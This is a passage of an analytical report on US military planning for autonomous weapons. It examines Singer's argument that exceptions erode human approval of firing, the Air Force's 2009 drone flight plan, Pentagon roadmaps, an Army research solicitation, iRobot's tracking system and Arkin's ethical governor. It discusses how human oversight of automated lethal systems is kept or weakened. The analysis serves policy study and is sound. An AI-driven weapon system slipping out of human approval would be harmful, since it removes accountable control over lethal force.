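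Some of the resistance described as cultural may have been ordinary engineering doubt. Flight International's *LOCAAS seeks to add man-in-loop* reported that the Air Force had questions about the accuracy and reliability of autonomous targeting. A handful of successful tests could not show how often the software would mistake a bus for a launcher on unfamiliar terrain. Officers were also used to being able to change their minds after releasing a weapon. A laser-guided bomb typically falls for less than 30 seconds, and the operator can call off the hit by switching off the laser. LOCAAS flew for much longer, so more could change on the ground before it struck. In an October 2005 test, it flew more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes and was redirected on the way, according to SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005).

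Still, Watts had good reason to take culture seriously. Laser-guided bombs proved very effective in Vietnam in 1972, but the Air Force did not fully embrace them until 1991. He blamed much of the delay on fighter pilots who prized their own skill at dive bombing, though the bombs also needed clear air. The Navy's submariners, by contrast, adopted homing torpedoes almost at once, because an unguided torpedo had little chance of hitting a submarine that could turn and dive. On his account, a force adopts a new kind of weapon early when the old kind cannot do the job.

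Watts did not apply this rule to the firing decision, but it fits rather well. It explains why navies accepted Phalanx. The Air Force had little to gain from letting software choose, because Predator crews could find and attack people while keeping every step of human approval. The rule also implies that the refusal might not last if human control stopped working, for instance against an enemy who could jam the links.

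### Do the exceptions add up?

Singer thought the refusal would wear away. He gave his argument as a series of examples, but it can be set out in steps:

1. Officers begin with the rule that no robot fires unless a person approves.
2. An enemy can cut the link, so they allow a robot to fire when it has lost contact.
3. A sniper can escape while the operator decides, so they allow it to fire back.
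4. Attacks on machines seem less troubling than attacks on people, so they allow it to attack weapons and vehicles.
5. Robots build up a good record under these exceptions, and people trust them with more.
6. In the end the exceptions cover most of the fighting, and little is left of the rule.

Singer is predicting how institutions behave. He does not claim that accepting one exception logically commits someone to accepting the next, so refuting him requires showing that officers would draw a line and keep to it, not just that they could.

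Step 2 starts from a real need for a robot that does something sensible when it loses contact, such as driving home or holding fire. Somebody would have to decide that it should shoot instead, and there are good reasons not to. The robot would be acting alone when nobody could see what it was doing, and the enemy would choose when that happened by switching on a jammer.

The technical gap in step 3 is small, as the officer with the laser rangefinder said, but the consequences differ much more, since a laser spot on the wrong person does no harm and a bullet may kill him. Noah Shachtman, who edited *Wired* magazine's military coverage, told Singer that people feel differently "about the counterpunch than the punch", so return fire is probably the exception they would accept most easily.

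The case for letting robots return fire may also be the easiest to stretch. Singer reports that the Pentagon had already taken the legal position that its drones have a right to self-defence, which goes beyond returning fire because it includes firing first at an anti-aircraft radar that has illuminated them with its beam. But this position concerns when an attack is lawful, not who decides on it, so a pilot in Nevada could still make the decision.

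Step 4 had some official backing. In 2006 a Pentagon safety group discussed letting armed robots "shoot to destroy hostile weapons systems but not suspected combatants". Singer remarked that this would let robots shoot at tanks and jeeps, but not at the people in them. Canning proposed a similar rule to win the lawyers' approval. He recognised that robots would often be unable to avoid killing people, or would be meant to kill them. For those cases he suggested adjustable autonomy, in which a robot would normally ask a person first but could be authorised to act alone in some circumstances.

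Singer's worry seems most justified here, because Canning's exception for machines came with another for people already attached to them. If the level of autonomy is adjustable, crews can also change it under pressure, as they did with Patriot's automatic mode.

Step 5 rests on a remark by John Tirpak of *Air Force Magazine*, who expected that once robots had a record of finding the right targets, "machines will be trusted". There is some historical support for this in Work's account, which says the American military gave software one function after another, such as pointing out targets, ranking them and timing the shot, until some weapons did them all. But the Air Force did not trust LOCAAS even after it tested well, which is evidence against Tirpak's prediction.

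A good record in one job is also weak evidence of performance in another. Even if Phalanx shot down missiles reliably for 30 years, that would not show that software can recognise an insurgent. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why they acted as they did. Engineers train modern machine-learning systems instead of writing out their rules, and cannot reliably predict what these systems will do in conditions unlike their training. Trust in the older weapons should therefore not carry over to the newer ones, although people may extend it anyway.

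A bad accident or a formal review could stop the sequence. The Patriot shootdowns reversed it for a time, and reviews can force someone to take responsibility for each step. An article on War on the Rocks, a security-policy site, explains that under the Pentagon's directive some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Defences for bases and ships are exempt from this extra review, so an old exception has become permanent, though it has not so far abolished the rule.

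Singer thought that law might work. In his essay on the laws of war, he proposed that robots should use only non-lethal weapons autonomously, that a person should authorise any use of lethal weapons, and that programmers and commanders should answer for what their machines do. He also considered a ban like the one on chemical weapons. This is hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere that autonomous armed robots "are coming to war", unless he meant that they would come if nobody acted.

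All of these restraints are weaker if an enemy does not observe them. Watts considered autonomous robotic weapons inevitable in the long run, and he left open whether China would share the American reluctance.

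## What did the US Air Force's 2009 plan say about machines that decide to kill?

The Air Force had let LOCAAS wither at least partly because it wanted a person to be able to check the target. In 2009 its leaders nevertheless approved the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047*, a long-range plan in which aircraft might one day choose and attack targets by themselves. The plan covers drones of every size, from insect-sized spy drones to tankers, up to the service's centenary in 2047. Only a few of its 82 pages deal with machines that decide to kill, but some of the press wrote about little else.

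Michael Donley, the civilian secretary of the Air Force, and General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, signed the plan. They approved it on 23 June, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009), after a task force under Colonel Eric Mathewson developed it. Their approval makes the plan much better evidence of official thinking than the article by Adams, a retired officer.

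### What the signatures committed the Air Force to

Signing the plan committed the Air Force to rather little. The planners called it "an actionable plan" and listed 19 immediate actions, but the Air Force would take these only if it could find the money after weighing them against existing programmes. None of the actions concerned a weapon that picks its own targets. They included setting up two squadrons for small drones, demonstrating automatic take-off and landing for the Reaper (the Predator's larger successor), and encrypting both aircraft's radio links.

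The plan was not a requirement either. The planners said they had not carried out a capabilities-based assessment, the study that starts the Pentagon's formal process for setting requirements. They hoped their work would feed into later studies, and they meant to put the plan itself through the requirements process by the end of September 2009.

The lack of a requirement is weaker evidence here than it would be for most weapons, because the Air Force had bought all its existing drones without first going through the formal requirements process. The Predator and the Global Hawk began as demonstration projects, and officials completed the paperwork only at the end of the demonstrations. The Reaper's paperwork came when Congress provided the money. If a war created enough demand, the Air Force could presumably acquire a more autonomous aircraft the same way.

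The Air Force also shared the plan with its suppliers, which can help bring about what a forecast predicts. On 23 July, General David Deptula, the Air Force's intelligence and surveillance chief, and Mathewson presented the slides *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047* at the Pentagon (Deptula, 2009). The slides listed among the aims an industry that knew "what technologies to invest in". The following week the service held a three-day meeting with companies to discuss the plan, as it had announced in *Air Force to host UAS Summit July 28-30* (U.S. Air Force, 2009).

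### "Path to Autonomy", claim by claim

The main passage on lethal decisions is section 4.6, "Path to Autonomy". It starts with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a common military description of how a fighter makes decisions. The U.S. Air Force predicted that by 2047 technology would be able to cut the time for the whole loop to "micro or nano-seconds", and compared the advantage to a chess master's over proficient players.

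The nanosecond figure can only describe the computing between sensing a target and striking it, because the whole process takes far longer. Light from a truck three kilometres away takes about 10,000 nanoseconds to reach the drone's camera, and a missile then needs many seconds to reach the truck. Still, no person could approve decisions at that speed. Even a machine that made one decision every microsecond would make 250,000 in the quarter of a second a person might take to react to a simple signal.

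The planners next predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than in it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". They did not specify which decisions. Elsewhere in the plan, "man on the loop" means supervising an unmanned aircraft. A pilot who watches four drones fly themselves home is on the loop in that sense, but could still be the one who decides whether they fire. DiNapoli complained about this ambiguity.

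The planners also expected artificial intelligence to let machines make combat decisions, within the limits of law and policy, "without necessarily requiring human input". They clearly had killing in mind, because the plan's next paragraph is about "lethal combat decisions", although a combat decision could also be as harmless as dodging a missile.

The most important condition in that paragraph is that permission for a machine to make lethal decisions was "contingent upon political and military leaders resolving legal and ethical questions". The planners listed the questions: whether machines should have this ability at all, when to use it, who would be responsible for mistakes, and how far to limit the machines' autonomy. Leaders could answer no to the first question, so the condition was more than a formality, at least on paper.

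The plan also briefly discussed nuclear weapons. It said that guidance for missions such as nuclear strike "may be technically feasible before UAS safeguards are developed", and gave a headquarters office a central part in working out what role drones should have in the nuclear forces. The quoted wording is confusing, but it seems to mean that the technology might arrive before the means of controlling it.

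If leaders allowed some autonomy, commanders would have to be able to adjust it by type of mission, and sometimes by phase, "just as they set rules of engagement" for their troops. A commander might let a drone find its own way to a road in Afghanistan but require a person's approval before it fired at anyone there. In a war against an army with tanks, the same commander might let it attack any tank in a certain valley. This approach is close to Canning's adjustable autonomy and has the same weakness.

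Humans would also keep the ability to override the machine "instantaneously". This is hard to reconcile with a machine that decides in microseconds. A supervisor could not veto the decision to attack a truck before the machine acted on it, but could stop the drone from attacking a second truck, and might be able to steer a slow weapon away from the first. With a fast weapon, the human would in effect be out of the loop.

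The planners wrote that ethical discussions and policy decisions "must take place in the near term" to guide the technology rather than let it develop on its own. This is the most cautious sentence in the passage, but the planners did little to act on it. Their four immediate policy actions dealt with access to civilian airspace, logistics reviews, the requirements process and job categories for drone crews. They assigned no office to start the ethical debate and set no deadline for it. On the plan's timeline, "Autonomy" appears as a policy item only in the last period, from fiscal 2025 to 2047. The planners may have left the debate unscheduled because an Air Force task force cannot schedule one among politicians, but they could have scheduled one inside the Air Force.

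### Cranes, pilots and transit flights

The Air Force was about to introduce a much more mundane kind of autonomy. In their slides, Deptula and Mathewson illustrated the idea with a container port, where automation lets one operator run six cranes that would otherwise need four operators each. They wanted automation to reduce the need for pilots in the same way. Predator and Reaper patrols had grown from 5 in 2004 to 38 in 2009, and the service was about 100 drone pilots short.

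With one pilot per aircraft, 50 round-the-clock patrols would take 570 pilots, 500 to fly the patrols and 70 to fly aircraft to and from them. If one pilot could handle up to four aircraft, 250 would be enough. If the Air Force also automated half of the patrols, it would need 150. The slide gives the saving from 570 to 150 as 64 per cent, but it is 74 per cent, so the estimates were probably not very careful.

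In the Flight Plan, the U.S. Air Force expected the first steps to cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40 per cent. One pilot and four sensor operators would control up to four aircraft, but only in "benign operations" such as flying to the area of a mission. Each aircraft would still have its own person at the camera. The plan describes this stage as having a "man in the loop".

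Multi-aircraft control was also much further along than anything in the passage on lethal decisions. The planners mentioned "thousands of combat hours" of experience with an early form of it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit*, Mathewson told reporters that single-pilot control of several aircraft was being tested at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. He may have meant the improved version, which the service hoped to introduce by September 2010.

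The table grades each claim by the strongest kind of evidence it provides.

| Claim | Terms in the plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Decision cycle shrinks to micro- or nanoseconds | Technology "will be able to" do this in 2047 | Forecast |
| People move from in the loop to on it | "Increasingly", for "certain decisions" | Forecast |
| AI makes combat decisions without human input | Possible, within law and policy | Forecast |
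| Machines may make lethal decisions | Only if leaders first resolve legal and ethical questions | No authorisation |
| Commanders set the level of autonomy | "Must retain" this ability if leaders allow autonomy | Forecast, with a condition on the design |
| People can override the machine at once | Same condition | Forecast, with a condition on the design |
| Ethical debate in the near term | "Must take place", but with no office or date | None; a request to others |
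| Drones attack targets automatically | Fiscal 2025 to 2047, if law and policy allow | Forecast |
| One pilot flies several aircraft | Early form already used in combat; upgrade if funded | Fielding |
| Up to 40 per cent fewer operators for transit | Expected result of the upgrade | Forecast |

None of the plan's claims about machines that decide to kill qualifies even as research. The public text lists no funded project to build software that chooses targets, though the annexes on threats and on gaps in the Air Force's abilities are classified.

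### After 2025

The planners described the steps between the transit flights and full autonomy. A drone called a "loyal wingman" would accompany a crewed aircraft, attack air defences and carry extra weapons for the crew to use. Swarms of medium-sized drones would fly "lethal and non-lethal missions at the command of a single pilot". Neither description makes clear who would decide to fire. The pilot might approve each target or just send the swarm into an area.

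The last period of the timeline, which began in October 2024, includes "Auto Tgt Engage" and "Autonomous Fight". The U.S. Air Force again stated its condition, writing that artificial intelligence would enable complex decisions "assuming legal and policy decisions allow". It also acknowledged that existing software usually recognised a target by comparing sensor data with a stored template, which took longer as the types of target and surroundings multiplied. Much of this software looked only for military equipment, and the Air Force expected enemies to find ways to fool it.

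The planners concluded that autonomous targeting systems would have to be able to learn. That might solve the problem of templates, but it would make the other problem worse, which the planners did not discuss. A commander can check a list of templates before a mission but cannot easily check what a machine will have learned by the end of it.

In a passage on radio links, the Air Force's 2009 plan recommended that the service keep developing crewed aircraft alongside drones, in case an enemy cut the links or the country lacked "the political will to use autonomous strikes". The Air Force could then still threaten important targets in either case.

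### What the headlines kept and dropped

At the press conference on 23 July, the Air Force's leaders talked mostly about people. *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*, Gilmore's article for the military's own press service, reports that General William Fraser, the vice chief of staff, said airmen were "involved in every step of the process", and that Deptula thought replacing fighter pilots was a long way off. Mathewson called the plan's contents "concepts and possibilities that will fill in and morph over time".

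Some journalists followed their lead. The *New York Times* story *Air Force Report Envisions a Broader Use of Drones* (Drew, 2009) opened with drones that could do the work of bombers and cargo planes or spy inside a room. The technology press led with section 4.6. Nextgov's *U.S. Air Force envisions drone that makes attack decisions by itself* carries the headline of *Computerworld*'s story. "Envisions" is a fair verb for a forecast, and the story opened by saying only that such aircraft "could" decide whether to fire by 2047, but that opening sentence did not mention that someone would have to permit this first.

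The Air Force had given a period in which the technology might be ready, but Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* presented this as a delivery date, stating that the Air Force "plans to have these dudes operational by 2047". The short article mentioned the human override, the limits of law and policy, and the idea that people would monitor the machines, and it called the plan "extremely vague". But it left out the unresolved legal and ethical questions.

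Gadget bloggers were not the only ones to overstate the plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), by a retired Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, described drones flying as wingmen and carrying out "autonomous tasks such as employing air-to-air or air-to-ground weapons", which goes further than the plan's account of the loyal wingman. The colonel discussed obstacles at length, including training, airspace, radio links and the culture of pilots, but omitted the legal and ethical ones. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2009), the commentary that cited homing torpedoes as a precedent, was more exact in describing the prediction as one about the "eventual availability" of software, not its purchase or use.

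### A destination or an open question?

There is a good case that the planners had already chosen full autonomy as their goal and left open only whether it would be allowed. They called the last stage of their timeline a "Path Toward Full Autonomy" and said it would result in a "revolution in the roles of humans in air warfare". One of their ten basic assumptions was that combat in 2047 would "necessitate" unmanned systems that move directly from perceiving to acting, an ability they called "critical to countering" enemy drones that were becoming more automated. Planners who thought they would need this ability were probably not neutral about whether they got it. Their phrase "political will" also makes a refusal sound more like a failure of nerve than a considered decision.

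Harris went further in *Out of the Loop*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. He wrote that people would be out of the loop by mid-century, when the plan took full effect. This contradicts the plan's wording, since the planners promised an override, but it may still be a fair prediction of how their machines would work in practice, given the speeds they expected.

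The opposite case rests on how little the planners asked for. They requested neither an autonomous weapon nor the authority to use one. They wanted leaders to decide whether machines should have the ability to decide to kill, early enough to influence the technology, and they recommended keeping crewed aircraft in case the answer was no. An Air Force determined to have such weapons could have left all of this out. The officers who approved these conditions would have retired long before anyone could hold them to their word, but the same is true of the plan's bold predictions about 2047.

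The two readings are more compatible than they look. The Air Force seems to have wanted machines that could decide to kill, or at least not to be without them if an enemy had them, while leaving people above it to decide whether to permit their use. The headlines were right to notice this, but the Air Force wanted an option, and the evidence even for that is a forecast, though one signed by senior officials.

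Deptula's view makes the plan look less like a settled decision. After retiring, he told Harris that an enemy could cut a drone's links and that autonomy was one way around this. But he said the country was "not ready today, and may never be" to press a button, let the aircraft drop its bombs and ask afterwards what it had hit.

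## What did other Pentagon plans and research contracts ask for?

*In the Loop?* came out six months before the Air Force plan of July 2009, so Singer built his case from older documents: an Army study from 2004, a Joint Forces Command report that he dated to 2005, a Pentagon safety group's discussion from 2006, an Army solicitation from 2007 and a Navy concept paper from 2008. He thought they contradicted officials who repeatedly said that humans would always be in the loop. But he quoted only a few words from each, and in some cases the words he left out matter a good deal.

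### The Joint Forces Command report

Joint Forces Command, which the Pentagon abolished in 2011, developed and tested ideas for how the services could fight together. According to Singer, its report *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop* suggested that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years.

Copies of Joint Forces Command's *Unmanned Effects* are very hard to find. A librarian at the Naval War College wrote in 2014 that a search of the Pentagon's technical archive did not find it, and the command's website had already stopped working. The librarian gave the report's number as 03-10, and such numbers often begin with the year. For example, the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Perspective* (2003) has the number SAB-TR-03-01. The command therefore probably wrote *Unmanned Effects* in 2003, before American troops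 had more than a few ground robots in Iraq. If so, its forecast was not based on their experience with the thousands that arrived later.

The title is weak evidence of what the command wanted. "Taking the human out of the loop" could describe a goal or a trend, and the loop could mean steering a robot or deciding to fire. Singer's summary of the forecast is also ambiguous, because a robot that drives itself to a roadside bomb is an autonomous robot on a battlefield. The command was presumably thinking of more than bomb disposal when it chose that title, but the report is still a forecast. It also came from an organisation that mainly produced ideas and experiments, while the services bought the weapons.

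Hogan (2003), a Navy lieutenant commander, wrote more cautiously about the same prospect. His *UCAVs*, a student paper at the Naval War College, reported that "future plans" for armed drones included a fully autonomous mode, in which the aircraft would recognise targets and attack them without human intervention. He assumed that neither the technology nor the rules of engagement would allow this in the near term, and the rest of the paper is about drones with a person in the loop. The paper had no official standing, but it suggests that an officer could treat full autonomy as a familiar idea and still not expect it soon.

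The Air Force's scientific advisers also wanted more autonomy, but for a different purpose. They wanted drones to perform better and each operator to handle more aircraft, and they considered automation, operator controls and software that can change a mission's plan in flight the main limits on both. They recommended research on all three. Any drone that fought by itself would have needed such technology too, but progress had been slow. The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board had made a similar recommendation in 1996, and found seven years later that "little work has been done".

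### The joint roadmaps

The Pentagon's central staff planned for all the services together. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* merged what had been separate plans for aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. The department meant it to guide spending, and so listed the four missions for which it most urgently needed unmanned systems:

1. reconnaissance and surveillance
2. identifying and designating targets
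3. finding and destroying mines and roadside bombs
4. detecting chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards.

Of the tasks in these plans, identifying and designating targets comes closest to the firing decision. The Defense Department considered it a shortfall that its drones could not reliably identify military targets and locate them precisely in real time. It wanted shorter delays and better accuracy for satellite-guided bombs. A drone designates a target by marking it or passing on its coordinates so that a weapon can hit it. This speeds up the steps before the decision to fire, but a person can still make that decision, so a request for faster identification was not necessarily a request for a machine that decides whether to kill.

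The department also set itself six broad goals, the fourth of which was to introduce "standardized and protected positive control measures" for unmanned systems "and their associated armament". Positive control usually means that only authorised people can direct a weapon, and the word "protected" suggests a concern that enemies might jam the link or take it over. This goal counts against the view that the Pentagon was eager to give up control of its armed robots.

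But the goal of positive control does not promise that a person would approve every shot. A ship's captain can put the Phalanx gun on "hold fire" at any time, which is arguably positive control, but in automatic mode the gun fires without his approval. The goal is therefore compatible with a human "on the loop", who can stop the weapon, as well as one "in the loop", who must approve each shot.

Autonomy comes first among the roadmap's 17 technology objectives, which might look like a sign of priority. The list is alphabetical. Weapons come last.

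The Department of Defense promised that later editions of the roadmap would add methods, measures of progress and assignments for meeting its goals, and planned the next edition for January 2009. The department had called the earlier roadmap "the plan for future prioritization and funding". The 2009 roadmap committed no money and was less binding in that respect.

The 2009 edition, however, was much more explicit about the firing decision and kept humans in full control for "a significant period". Critics could fairly point out that this was a time limit, which the 2007 goal of positive control did not have. But the department also named legal and safety obstacles that it did not expect to overcome soon, and it set no date for overcoming them.

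Both roadmaps came out while unmanned fleets were growing very fast, and some forecasts at the time simply extended that growth. The growth did not last, and a later edition, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, explained a budget that would shrink over five years from a request of $5.6 billion for fiscal 2013.

### What the "quickdraw" study compared

Singer's earliest example is Army research from 2004 on armed ground robots. He reported that the research found that "instituting a 'quickdraw' response" made them much more effective than unarmed robots, which had to call on other units to fire. He took this as a sign that the Army was already finding reasons to remove the human.

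The comparison he quoted does not show that, because the two groups of robots differed in at least one other way. Only one group had guns. Suppose a robot sees a gunman who stays in view for 30 seconds. An unarmed robot reports him, and artillery shells arrive five minutes later, when he has gone. An armed robot hits him whether it fires by itself after one second or waits ten seconds for its operator to approve the shot, so all of the gain in this example comes from the gun.

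If the gunman shows himself for only five seconds, the operator is too slow and removing the human does help. To find out how often this happens, a researcher would need a third group, made up of armed robots that wait for approval. The sentence Singer quoted includes no such group.

It is also unclear what the "quickdraw" response was. "Instituting" a response sounds like programming a rule into the robot, which favours Singer's reading, but a soldier with a remote-controlled gun can fire quickly too. We can't tell from the word "effective" how many of the wrong people the robots would have shot, because a robot that fires at everything it sees might do very well in an exercise with no civilians.

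The study is evidence that the Army paid for research on armed robots and liked the results, but by itself it is very weak evidence about who should decide whether to fire.

### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems, the Army's huge programme to equip new brigades with networked vehicles, drones and ground robots, is a better guide to what the Army wanted at the time. Because the programme was set up to develop and buy equipment, its plans are evidence of what the Army required. They required a team of ten robots to get permission from its two human supervisors before firing.

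Of the documents in dispute, the Army programme's had the most money behind it, and it required human approval before the robots fired. The programme's engineers must have known that this would slow the robots down in a heavy fight, but they kept the rule anyway.

The Army did want robots to do many other things by themselves. In *Collaborative Tactical Behaviors for Autonomous Ground and Air Vehicles*, Albus, Barbera and colleagues described tactical behaviours for such vehicles as of high interest to the Army and critical to including robots in the programme. The Army was defining these behaviours for units ranging from a single vehicle to a company. A simple example might be two vehicles taking turns to cross open ground, one moving while the other covers it.

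The example also shows why manoeuvre is hard to separate from fire. A vehicle that covers another has to be ready to shoot, and it is of little use if permission arrives after the enemy has fired. An engineer who automated the movement perfectly would soon have a practical reason to ask for automated firing too. This is the kind of pressure Singer had in mind, and it exists even in a programme with a clear rule.

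The rule was never put to that test because the robots lost their funding. Citizendium's encyclopedia article *Future Combat Systems* says the Army stopped funding the Armed Robotic Vehicle and two classes of drone for budgetary reasons. It also describes four proposals for shrinking the programme, none of which would have developed or bought the planned ground robots. The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009.

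The armed robots were among the first things to be cut. If the army had thought it could not fight without them, it would presumably have looked for savings elsewhere. But the cancellation isn't evidence of a moral judgement on armed robots, because the planned crewed vehicles were cancelled too.

### The full sentence in the Army's solicitation

Singer wrote that by 2007 the Army had called for proposals for a system that could carry out "[f]ully autonomous engagement without human ...". This is his strongest quotation because, unlike "taking the human out of the loop", it leaves little doubt that the system would attack targets without human involvement.

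Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted a longer passage from the solicitation in a technical report the same year. He identified it as topic A07-032, on planning and "collaborative engagement" with unmanned systems. The Army was paying Arkin to work out how software could keep an armed robot within the laws of war. He summarized that project in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009).

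In that passage, the Army predicted that armed unmanned systems would become extremely common and would therefore have to operate by themselves for long periods and attack hostile targets together, within specified rules of engagement. It wanted the "final decision on target engagement" left to the human operator. It then added that "Fully autonomous engagement without human intervention should also be considered, under user-defined conditions". In the same sentence, it asked companies to consider both lethal and non-lethal means.

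The Army's first choice was a human in the loop, and full autonomy was an extra. Singer's paraphrase is not false, because a company that answered the whole call would have considered a system that could fire by itself. But it leaves out the Army's request for a human decision, which came just before the part he paraphrased.

"User-defined conditions" probably means that soldiers or commanders would specify in advance when the system could act alone, which amounts to blanket approval. Such conditions limit the machine, but a person still doesn't decide whether it fires.

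Read in context, the sentence is still evidence of interest, but weaker evidence. Some part of the Army wanted to know in 2007 whether robots could attack without a human decision, and was prepared to pay for an answer. Whoever reviewed the topic apparently did not consider the idea off limits. The Army's offer to pay went a step beyond the Air Force's plan two years later, which predicted such machines but offered no money for them. But the offer was only for research, and the Army had not said that it needed the ability, let alone that anyone could use it.

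### What iRobot was paid to develop

The Army published the topic under a programme that reserves research money for small companies. A company first gets a small contract to show that its idea could work (Phase I), and may then get a larger one to develop it (Phase II). One award from this programme, "Collaborative Engagement with Unmanned Systems", went to iRobot, the maker of the PackBot, and looks like the obvious follow-up to the sentence about full autonomy.

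iRobot's award came from a different solicitation than the sentence Arkin quoted. The government's record of the award, SBIR's *Collaborative Engagement with Unmanned Systems* (2008), lists the topic as A06-052, from the second round of 2006. The quoted sentence comes from A07-032, in the second round of 2007. The services published their topics together in these rounds, so Navy topics give the opening dates. The 2006 round opened for proposals on 14 June 2006 (Navy SBIR, *Data Fusion Handoff*, 2006) and the 2007 round on 14 May 2007 (Navy SBIR, *Modeling and Simulation for Information Operations Training*, 2007). The Army seems to have returned to a subject it had raised eleven months earlier. It may have used similar language both times, but the award is not evidence of what the Army bought in response to the 2007 sentence.

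The award still shows what "collaborative engagement" meant to a company paid to work on it. iRobot received $119,716 for Phase I in 2007 and $729,247 for Phase II, which ran from December 2007 to December 2009.

In its Phase I summary, in Inknowvation's *Collaborative Engagement with Unmanned Systems*, iRobot promised soldiers "adaptive, dynamic execution of autonomous target engagement", which sounds very much like robots that fire by themselves. iRobot also promised a human supervisor who could monitor the whole mission and correct it while it was under way, and listed "human-in-the-loop" among its keywords. A supervisor who only monitors and corrects would be on the loop rather than in it, so the summary and the keyword do not quite match. iRobot may not have thought the difference important at this stage.

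By Phase II, iRobot had dropped the phrase about autonomous engagement and described a manpower problem instead. Soldiers were fighting small groups and even single combatants, each surveillance robot needed its own operator, and the operators had trouble coordinating. The company proposed that one operator direct several robots, which would work by themselves for long periods and together "pinpoint targets of interest". Its new keywords included aerial reconnaissance and tracking elusive targets.

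A patent application gives a fuller picture of the design. Cheung, Yamauchi and colleagues (2010), in *Collaborative Engagement for Target Identification and Tracking*, described a drone and a ground robot that follow a person through a city. Carol Cheung led the Army project, and iRobot filed the first version three months after Phase II began, so the two are very probably related. In outline, the system works like this:

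1. The drone and the ground robot send video to an operator, who picks out a target.
2. The drone works out the target's coordinates from its own position and sends them to the ground robot.
3. The ground robot plans a route to a place from which it can see the target, or soon will, and drives there while avoiding obstacles.
4. When a building hides the target from one machine, another keeps it in view. If the target goes indoors, the drone circles the building and watches for it to come out.
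5. The machines keep exchanging estimates of where the target is and how uncertain they are, and combine them.

iRobot called the last step decentralised data fusion. For example, the drone might place a man 100 metres along an alley, give or take 20 metres, while the ground robot places him at 110 metres, give or take 10. If their errors are independent, a standard method weights each estimate by one over the square of its error, here 1/400 and 1/100. The ground robot's estimate counts four times as much, so the combined estimate is (100 + 4 × 110) / 5 = 108 metres, give or take about 9.

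Together, the two machines can locate the man more accurately than either could alone, but they can't determine whether he is an insurgent or a civilian. A third robot would further reduce the error in his location, but it wouldn't help the Army tell which he is.

The inventors left it to the operator to choose the target and decide whether to attack. The machines would "pursue and engage the target on command from an operator", and in the broadest version one person could use them to find, track or destroy "selected targets". The word "engagement" in the title is misleading for readers used to the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, where engaging a target means firing at it. In the application's main claim, a "collaborative engagement system" is one that keeps a target in sight.

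iRobot began with a vague promise of autonomous engagement and later described a system in which software does the searching and following, and a person decides whom to follow and whether to attack. But a patent application shows only what a company hopes to own, and iRobot could have built a version that fired by itself without mentioning it there.

### How typical were these documents?

Singer looked for documents that proposed removing the human, and in an organisation as large as the Pentagon he was bound to find some. One sentence in one topic is a small part of the U.S. Army's programme for small companies, which published 245 topics in fiscal 2005 alone and made 705 Phase I and 123 Phase II awards. The programme's budget for the following year was $243 million, and iRobot's Phase II award would have been about 0.3 per cent of that.

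A budget gives a less selective sample of the work the Pentagon funded. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (February 2006) listed the projects of the Joint Robotics Program, which funded much of the Pentagon's work on ground robots. They included bomb disposal, a common standard that lets different robots communicate, better mobility, and Gladiator, the Marines' armed robot. Judging by their names, none was meant to let robots choose their own targets.

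Singer's method still has some merit. The documents came from different offices over several years, and none of their writers seems to have ruled out machines ever making the decision to fire. Cohen had said that people would *always* want humans in the loop, but even the Pentagon's most cautious planners were not willing to write "always". The documents are good evidence against Cohen's claim, but much weaker evidence that the armed forces wanted humans out of the loop, because the more boldly worded passages tended to be less binding.

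| Document | Date | Wording on the human role | Grade | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Forces Command, *Unmanned Effects* | Probably 2003; Singer gives 2005 | "Taking the Human Out of the Loop" | Forecast | The Pentagon abolished the command in 2011 |
| Army "quickdraw" study | 2004 | Armed robots "much more effective" than unarmed ones | Research | Future Combat Systems still required permission to fire |
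| Future Combat Systems | Cancelled 2009 | Two people supervise ten robots, which need permission to fire | Requirement, for a human in the loop | The Army cut the armed robot before the Pentagon cancelled the programme |
| Joint roadmap for 2007-2032 | 2007 | "Positive control measures" for armed systems | Requirement for four other missions; forecast on technology | A new edition in 2009 |
| Joint roadmap for 2009-2034 | 2009 | Human control of firing "for a significant period" | Forecast | Later editions, with shrinking budgets from 2013 |
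| Army solicitation A07-032 | 2007 | Final decision left to the operator; full autonomy to "also be considered" | Research | No known weapon |
| iRobot award under A06-052 | 2007-2009 | One operator, several robots that "pinpoint targets" | Research | A patent application for a tracking system that attacks on an operator's command |

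## What did the engineers say?

Engineers who built or studied armed robots knew their military customers from answering solicitations, briefing officers and learning which parts of a proposal the Pentagon would pay for. Many also depended on those customers for money, so their accounts should be read with some caution.

Ronald Arkin was especially well placed to know what the armed forces wanted. The Army Research Office, which funds university science, paid for his three-year project on keeping armed robots within the laws of war. Between April 2007 and October 2009 he gave 26 talks, some of them to defence audiences, including an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots, a workshop of the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia.

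In 2009 he wrote that people still made the decision to use lethal force, but that targeting decisions were clearly moving to the machine as robots became more autonomous. He presented this as his own observation, not as something an officer had told him.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's project produced software that could stop a robot from firing. He designed it with a graduate student and an undergraduate, and called it an "ethical governor" after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons.

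Before a mission, a person has to authorise the robot to use lethal force and accept responsibility for it. After that, the governor deals with each possible shot in six steps:

1. The robot's control software proposes a shot.
2. The sensors supply evidence about the target: what kind of thing it is, such as a combatant, and a score, λ, for how certain this is.
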